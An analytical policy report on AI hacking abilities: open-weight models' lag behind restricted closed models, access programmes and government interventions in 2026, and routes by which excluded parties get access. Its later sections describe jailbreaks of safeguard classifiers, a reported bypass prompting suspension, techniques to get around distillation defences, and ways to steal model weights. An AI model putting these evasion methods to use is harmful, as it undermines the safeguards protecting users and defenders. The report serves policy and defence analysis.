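Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, almost five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap was broadly the same as the one it had measured in July.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model that matches Mythos 5 is probably about as good as Mythos Preview too. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which gives a rough estimate of how long Mythos Preview stayed ahead of open-weight models. The first such open-weight model arrived five months after Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months.

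A simple extrapolation would have predicted a longer wait, of 11 to 14 months, because Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight models had followed the old trend with a lag of 4 to 7 months. Moonshot therefore seems to have reproduced much of Mythos Preview's jump above the trend. This conclusion is tentative, because Epoch AI's estimate has a wide margin of error and relies mostly on tests of writing exploits, whereas AISI's December comparison used network attacks. Kimi K3 had been much weaker at exploits in July, and we can't tell from a network simulation whether its successor closed that gap.

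Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 in 2027. Recent lags between closed and open-weight models suggest this will happen in the first half of the year, unless tighter chip controls slow Chinese developers down.

### General ability

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the leading models in general ability since January. The estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on this index. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November. The scores are uncertain, however, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 ran from about 148 to 159.

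Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. It then averaged the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May. The 5% threshold is lenient, which shortens the measured lag. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

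Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each open-weight model lagged behind closed models at release. Raschka counted the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. These lags show no steady trend from 2024 to 2026. Epoch AI's average was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than in 2026.

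An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it launches, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between open-weight releases. The lag at launch is more useful to a defender who wants to know the earliest date on which attackers could have a given ability.

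When the aim is a national lead, the relevant gap is between models from different countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is longer than its average lag for open-weight models, so the two averages shouldn't be used interchangeably. They probably differ in part because some of the best open-weight models in earlier years were American.

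### Why one model can have several lags

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), gives another estimate for GLM-5.2, based on a different Artificial Analysis index. Estimates of how far behind GLM-5.2 was range from about three to seven months, depending on the test.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
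| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking ability | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Some of this variation is real, because a model can be good at one task and poor at another. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on Raschka's general index and about five months behind on simulated attacks. A model's general lag can therefore overstate or understate its lag in hacking. Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, both too close to 100% to reveal much difference in ability.

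Tuning to benchmarks can make a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, deliberately or by including similar problems in the training data. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it about two months behind at most. But on CAISI's own unpublished software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, a model four months older. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found lags of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests may measure different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Epoch AI also warns that tuning may make its four-month estimate too short.

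The estimate can err the other way if testers put too little effort into getting good results from open-weight models. A model does better with suitable instructions, tools and settings, and a determined attacker would spend time on these. AISI did not optimise its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result, so their true lag may be shorter than its figures.

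A low token limit can hide part of the newest models' advantage, because they gain most from a larger allowance. AISI checked for this on its narrow tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. Safeguards can also distort the comparison, because a model that refuses a task looks unable to do it. CAISI therefore tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

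The choice of starting date matters most for restricted models. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available. By that rule, the count for Anthropic's Mythos family starts in June, when Fable 5 went on sale, although selected partners had been using Mythos Preview for two months and Anthropic had used it even earlier. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with its general index, which leaves out models that lack enough public test results. If companies keep their best models private, the measured lag understates how long they alone had the ability.

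The same problem affects the other end of the measurement. Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers before it offered the model to customers in October and published the weights in November. A government with access to a developer's unreleased models could start using them before any outside tester did. A government could also obtain a substitute through theft or distillation. None of these events would appear in a published measurement.

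A well-equipped adversary can therefore have a substitute by the time the weights are published, and may have had one much earlier. An amateur who wants to run a model privately at home may have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

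## Restricted releases in practice, from GPT-2 to 2026

Whoever restricts access to an AI model can lift the restriction before anyone else has a substitute, or keep it after substitutes have appeared. AI developers have done both since 2019, and in 2026 the US government began to make some of these decisions for them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed in, but published only the smallest of four versions. It held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI recalls that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, expected the technology to be mature enough for disinformation within a year or two. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, a plan it called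 a staged release. Meanwhile, it let a few research groups study the unpublished model.

The largest version was exclusive for only about six of those nine months. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected similar web pages themselves. By November, other groups had released even larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged this but kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, which could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never dangerous enough for the delay to matter.

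### A plan for favouring defenders

OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-2 treated almost everyone outside the company alike. In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a more selective approach for AI hacking abilities. *Asymmetry by Design*, its paper by Shaun Ee and colleagues, proposes that developers decide who gets these abilities, and how early, so as to favour defence, an approach it calls differential access.

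Under Ee and colleagues' proposal, developers would promote access to low-risk abilities and help defenders adopt the tools. They would manage access to riskier abilities by vetting users, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Some defenders would still get access to those, so that they could prepare for when attackers had them too. Developers would choose among these approaches based on what the model could do and the role and competence of the defenders who wanted access.

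Competence is an awkward criterion for granting access. A bank with a large security team is easier to trust with a dangerous tool than a rural hospital with one technician, but the hospital probably needs the help more. All the access programmes of 2026 faced this problem.

### Two companies choose their users

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched eleven months later, was close to denial by default, with exceptions for defenders that Anthropic chose. In April it described the 40-odd organisations beyond its launch partners only as builders or maintainers of critical software. When it added about 150 more on 2 June, it said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare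 or communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly received access as well, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, though some outsiders had already used the model without permission. Under the April terms, partners were to tell one another what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

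Choosing partners by the reach of their code makes sense because when the maintainer of an operating system repairs a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits without needing the model. But the update doesn't help a hospital find the mistakes in its own network, and reach is closely tied to commercial size. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, so their competitors had a business reason to lobby as well as a defensive one.

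OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted only a version with fewer guardrails, which vetted researchers and organisations could use to hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks. Defenders without access to the restricted version could therefore still use the model, but not all of its functions. Hurel notes complaints from security researchers that they did not understand what kind of access the companies had given them.

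Anthropic adopted a similar design on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as one model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, passed requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 when separate AI systems called classifiers flagged them as risky. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking classifiers.

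From then on, anyone could reach the underlying model, and its hacking ability stayed exclusive only as long as the classifiers worked. Users can sometimes get past such safeguards with unusual instructions, called jailbreaks, and a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole range of blocked abilities. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty and failed, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It therefore aimed to make them slow and expensive to find, and it began keeping all traffic for 30 days to detect misuse afterwards.

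### The government steps in

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section and sets out voluntary arrangements. According to a summary the law firm WilmerHale published the same day, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, national security agencies use classified tests to decide which models the order covers. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release. The government may extend that early access to "trusted partners" it chooses, but it has no veto over the launch.

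Ten days later the government used a compulsory power, an export control against foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The letter gave no details. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

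Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, attackers could get everything in the Amazon report from other models despite the suspension.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the result covers only what the technique had produced so far. Even a bypass that has produced only harmless output can show attackers where to try next, and officials may have wanted it fixed before anyone learned what else it could produce. But that reasoning applies to every model with safeguards. Anthropic objected that if governments recalled products over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release anything.

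Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for the first institutions, including government agencies, on 26 June. The department's letter called the recipients "trusted partners", the phrase used in the executive order, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

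Anthropic also committed to giving officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for their tests. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that the next dispute would start from an agreed measure. One of the four proposed criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, which was the question in dispute in June.

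On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department partly readmitted Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, following a government request rather than an order. Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, which would give it much more control than being told who they were. The administration reportedly wanted time for US intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

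OpenAI complied but objected. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* reports that the company did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

In early August the government finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but reportedly decided not to publish it. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. That is a large omission if the aim is to deny access, because the best open-weight models had been only four to seven months behind on hacking tests. But the leading open-weight developers were Chinese, and a voluntary American framework could hardly have bound them.

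### From a partner list to an application form

Over the following months, Anthropic widened access to the model's capabilities without letting the new users instruct it directly. On 21 August it put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and announced that security vendors would build the model into their tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when customers receive only a specific result, such as a suggested patch, and cannot ask the model for anything else.

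This argument is stronger for exploits than for flaws. A customer who can't prompt the model can't ask it to write an attack, but a list of flaws in widely used code is also useful to an attacker, as the OpenBSD case showed. Anthropic intends the scans for code the customer owns, so the protection depends partly on how well Anthropic can verify ownership.

With Fable 5.1, released before October, the public model also regained the ability to look for software flaws. The classifiers still redirected requests to write exploits, carry out simulated break-ins or search compiled programs, whose original code the user does not have. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the change to more precise safeguards. Within six months of announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had itself given the public much of the flaw-finding ability that had been its main reason for withholding that model.

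On 6 October the company replaced its invitation list with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations. They need a paid account and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. It aims to answer within two days.
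- Red Team Access adds exploit writing and authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must attest to background checks and controlled devices and give evidence of professional work. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no deadline. Glasswing members moved into this tier.

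The arrangement was still in force in early December. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users in security and the life sciences. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. OpenAI also still had a separate version for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in the benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

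In April about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By December independent bug hunters with a passport could also apply, and might get an answer within two days. They would get a more limited version, because only organisations could get permission to write exploits. Wider access also gives thieves and impostors more accounts to target, which is presumably why Anthropic made it conditional on identity checks and data retention. From 15 December even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived access keys.

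### How long the restrictions lasted

| Release | Who had access | Who chose them | Stated reason | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version, 2019 | A few research groups | OpenAI | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Nearly 9 months | OpenAI completed its schedule, about 3 months after a replica appeared |
| Mythos-class models, from April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Anthropic | Ability to find and exploit flaws | 2 months for the model; exploit writing still restricted | Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards |
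| Fable 5, from 12 June | Nobody | Commerce Department | Possible jailbreak | 19 days | New classifier and agreement with the government |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | Nobody, then over 100 US institutions | Commerce Department | Possible jailbreak | 14 days for those institutions, longer for foreign partners | Government permission, in stages |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | A small group of partners | OpenAI and the US government | Time to identify threats | 12 days | Government clearance |

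Whenever a 2026 restriction in the table ended, it was because a company or an official had decided that wider access was acceptable, not because a rival had caught up. We therefore can't infer from these durations how long exclusivity could have lasted if the company or official had wanted to keep it. GPT-2 is the only case with a known date for an outside copy, and its restriction continued for months after the ability had stopped being exclusive. Something similar may now be happening with Mythos 5. Since 4 November anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well in simulated network attacks, so the limits on Mythos 5 probably deny attackers little. Limits on Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, may still have some effect.

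The government's interventions were too short to give defenders much head start. In the earlier worked example, defenders need three months on average to repair their systems and attackers need six to find a substitute. A 12-day window would give those defenders only about a 12% chance of finishing first. But repairs were not the stated purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview. The preview could have met its own aim, since 12 days may well be enough for an intelligence agency to learn what a model can do.

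### Whom selection left out

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, was reportedly not among the first to get Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had been discussing the model with federal officials. As a private company, Anthropic had no duty to give CISA access, and the government had no established way to request it. To address this, the June order directed the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, and other departments to help federal agencies, state and local governments, hospitals and banks obtain advanced AI tools.

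Small organisations found it harder to get access than government agencies did. They rarely maintain code that 100 million people depend on, and many would struggle to meet the security conditions even if Anthropic invited them. The conditions exist because an attacker could easily reach the model through a poorly protected account. Anthropic has tried to reach small defenders indirectly. A security firm can apply to use Mythos on its clients' behalf, provided that its own staff review the results and the clients never instruct the model. In August Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure open-source software. The credits pay for use of the model, so they are less help to volunteers who mainly lack time to review patches.

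Foreign defenders went without access the longest. The institutions that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. The government formally lifted its controls four days later, but Anthropic was still negotiating with it to restore access for other partners, both domestic and foreign. Mythos 5.1, released after the end of August, also went only to a set of American organisations at first. Lifting the controls had not restored the access that allies had in early June. The October programme is evidently open to at least some foreigners, since testing firms can qualify with CHECK, a British government accreditation. For the top tier, they must still pass a review in which the US government takes part.

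Hurel argues that the June cut-off showed allied countries they could lose a frontier model overnight if the US government chose. This strengthened the case for home-grown models. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a British group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK planned what it called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. Other countries were building on open-weight models. Singapore's national programme, for example, uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

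The order probably didn't cause most of this. Large policy packages take longer than a few days to prepare, and Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, in February. Hurel also doubts that such projects will bring real independence. More plausibly, the suspension strengthened existing plans by giving their supporters an example of the harm dependence could do. The effect on a US lead would then appear slowly, as foreign governments choose which models to use over the next few years.

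### Unpublished criteria and political leverage

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, sharply criticizes the government's role. He points out that the June order expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing". Less than two weeks later, the government forced two models off the market, and two weeks after that, OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request. Conner argues that OpenAI's consent was not really voluntary, because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

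WilmerHale had emphasised that developers would keep control over when they released their models. That was a fair reading of the order on the day Trump signed it, but it could not take into account that export controls gave the government another way to stop a release. Bove cites a report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, they support Conner's view that a company's refusal has consequences.

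Conner also worries about favouritism. The Defense Department had earlier designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Conner suggests that under secret rules, a president could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, and Conner offers no evidence that politics decided who got Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. Conner also grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

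There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the rules secret. If the threshold for hacking ability were public, adversaries could learn what American agencies are worried about, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The European Union is more open about its rules. Hurel notes that its AI Act lets officials examine general-purpose models on a published legal basis.

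The companies and the critics disagree less than the June dispute suggests. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power of that kind, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic also has a good deal of discretion in its own programme, since it can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its rules. But a security firm that Anthropic rejects can read the requirements, gather better evidence and apply again after seven days, whereas the government has published no requirements for getting on its list.

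## How excluded parties have obtained access or copied abilities

A person or company that cannot get onto a model's access list may still obtain its abilities another way. These methods differ in how much of the model's ability they give and in whether the provider can restore exclusive access.

| Route | What the excluded party gains | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's or contractor's account | Use of the model | Yes, once it notices |
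| Resale through an intermediary | Use of the model, with its safeguards | Yes, but resellers open new accounts |
| Distillation | A partial copy | No, it can only stop further collection |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | No |
| Disclosure by an insider | A login, the weights, or know-how for building a substitute | Only if it was a login |

Even a "yes" in the last column is incomplete, because nobody can take back an exploit that the model has already written. An outsider may also not need the model. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) points out that AI companies hold backlogs of thousands of newly found software flaws. A thief who took such a list would have much of what people fear an attacker could get from the model.

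### Mythos Preview's first two weeks

A few outsiders began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, based on one unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that member's credentials. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. They had reportedly learned about Anthropic's practices from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training company.

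Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or elsewhere beyond that environment. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic did not confirm this.

A group of users had unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model for at least two weeks. Bloomberg found that they still had access when the story came out, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In late April, the trade site VKTR reported only that Anthropic was investigating. The users apparently did no hacking with the model and tried it on harmless jobs such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

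David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. Lindner offered no evidence for this, but it is reasonable to infer that China could have gotten in. The method needed one real login and a good guess, and an intelligence service could manage both.

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA language models was worse because Meta could not reverse it. Meta announced the models in February and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan through a file-sharing network in which every downloader also passes copies on. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not delete them from private computers. Anthropic, by contrast, could shut out the Discord group as soon as it identified the account, which would have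 left the group with only its websites.

### Resellers and stolen keys

Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, Russia or Iran, but intermediaries sell them access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes "transfer stations" that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then pass on requests from people who could not get accounts themselves. One station served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, within days. One of these customers used Claude to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus.

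A buyer of resold access gets the same filters as any other customer, which limits the damage. But the provider cannot easily see who is behind an account, and criminals also steal keys from real customers. In one case Anthropic describes, extortionists used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

All the hacking cases in the September report involved ordinary commercial models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, though it can count only what it detected. The finding is plausible for Mythos, which is limited to a vetted list of users. A false name and a stolen card are enough to open an ordinary account, but not to get onto that list.

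### Copying a model from its answers

Suppose a company wants a cheap model that is good at mathematical word problems. It sends 100,000 problems to a stronger model and saves the replies, including the worked steps. It then trains its own model to produce the same replies to the same problems. Its model can learn a method from the worked steps, and would learn much less from the answers alone. Companies routinely distil their own models this way to make smaller versions. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model covertly and against the terms of service.

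Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and reporting much larger numbers for some of them. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days they cover.

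| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Of the other two, SenseTime allegedly bought saved conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly collected them by running its own resale service through a shell company.

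These totals probably overstate how much text went into training. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. It says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. Z.AI used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected.

Outsiders cannot check the account records behind the accusations. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* describes the February evidence as network addresses, request data and observations by other companies, and says that Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. The US government has backed the general accusation. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, including five of the seven that Anthropic has accused. The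 agencies said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and had also targeted OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory is useful corroboration, but some of it may rest on data that the same American companies supplied.

China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called an April White House memo on the subject "pure slander". In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American claims lacked any actual evidence and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry did not address the account figures that Anthropic had published in February. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment (*White House accuses Chinese company of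 distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

### What Kimi K3 shows

CyberScoop's article covered the most specific accusation. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, but he didn't say how the government knew.

The dates make it unlikely that Fable was the main source. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and then from 1 July. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so it had access to Fable for about 18 days at most. In the one ten-day sample Anthropic describes, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude, and the vast majority went to Opus models, which suggests an older source. Moonshot may well have distilled Claude for K3 without taking much from Fable.

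K3's test results don't settle the matter either. K3 did well on general tests but never completed a browser exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of advanced hacking to learn from and many of ordinary programming.

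This explanation fits K3's scores, but the scores alone can't show where its skills came from. Moonshot may instead have put less work into exploits, or tuned K3 to public tests of general ability. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking or biological abilities even when the copied conversations hardly touch on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a lack of hacking examples should have held K3 back less than The Decoder supposes.

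Opinions also differ on how much distillation matters to Chinese developers. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes one analyst who credits K3 with real algorithmic innovations and cites an engineer who considers the worries about distillation largely overblown. The best evidence that distillation does matter is a delayed release. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, which an unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed on better safeguards against distillation. This explanation rests on one anonymous source, and new chip restrictions threaten to delay the model further, but a developer would be unlikely to wait on a technique that made no difference.

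### Distillation and restricted models

Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 by September. A distillation campaign needs hundreds of thousands of answers or more, and a vetted partner whose account suddenly requested that many would stand out. Restricted access therefore seems a good defence against direct distillation.

A competitor can try to copy most of Mythos 5's general ability from Fable 5, the public version of the same model. Z.AI tried to extract Fable's hacking skills while preparing GLM-5.3, but Anthropic says Z.AI gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI then took hacking solutions from another American company's leading model and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them, having judged that both models had weaker safeguards. Preventing competitors from copying a skill therefore requires every company with a good enough public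 model to protect it.

Providers have made distillation more work. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and since Fable 5.1 new customers cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal the full reasoning. Developers keep looking for ways around such measures. One developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

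The law is a weaker barrier. Lohn told the commission in April that it was unclear whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

### Stolen weights and disloyal insiders

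Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that a thief could also study the weights to build a competing model. Lohn argues that withholding Mythos gave China an extra reason to try to steal it, because a government that cannot buy access to a model has to steal it to learn what it can do.

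*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, is the standard study of how weights could be stolen and how to protect them. It lists 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to attacking a supplier, and defines five levels of security, from the first, which can stop amateurs, to the fifth, which could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to the study, AI companies at the time could not reach the fifth level without years of work and help from national security agencies. It recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hardening the systems through which everyone else uses the model.

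Large models are harder to steal unnoticed because copying them takes time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy that much in about eight hours. If the company capped the flow of data out of the system at one megabyte a second, the theft would take about a month and be much easier to notice. The cap would not stop an insider who could carry the weights out on a disk.

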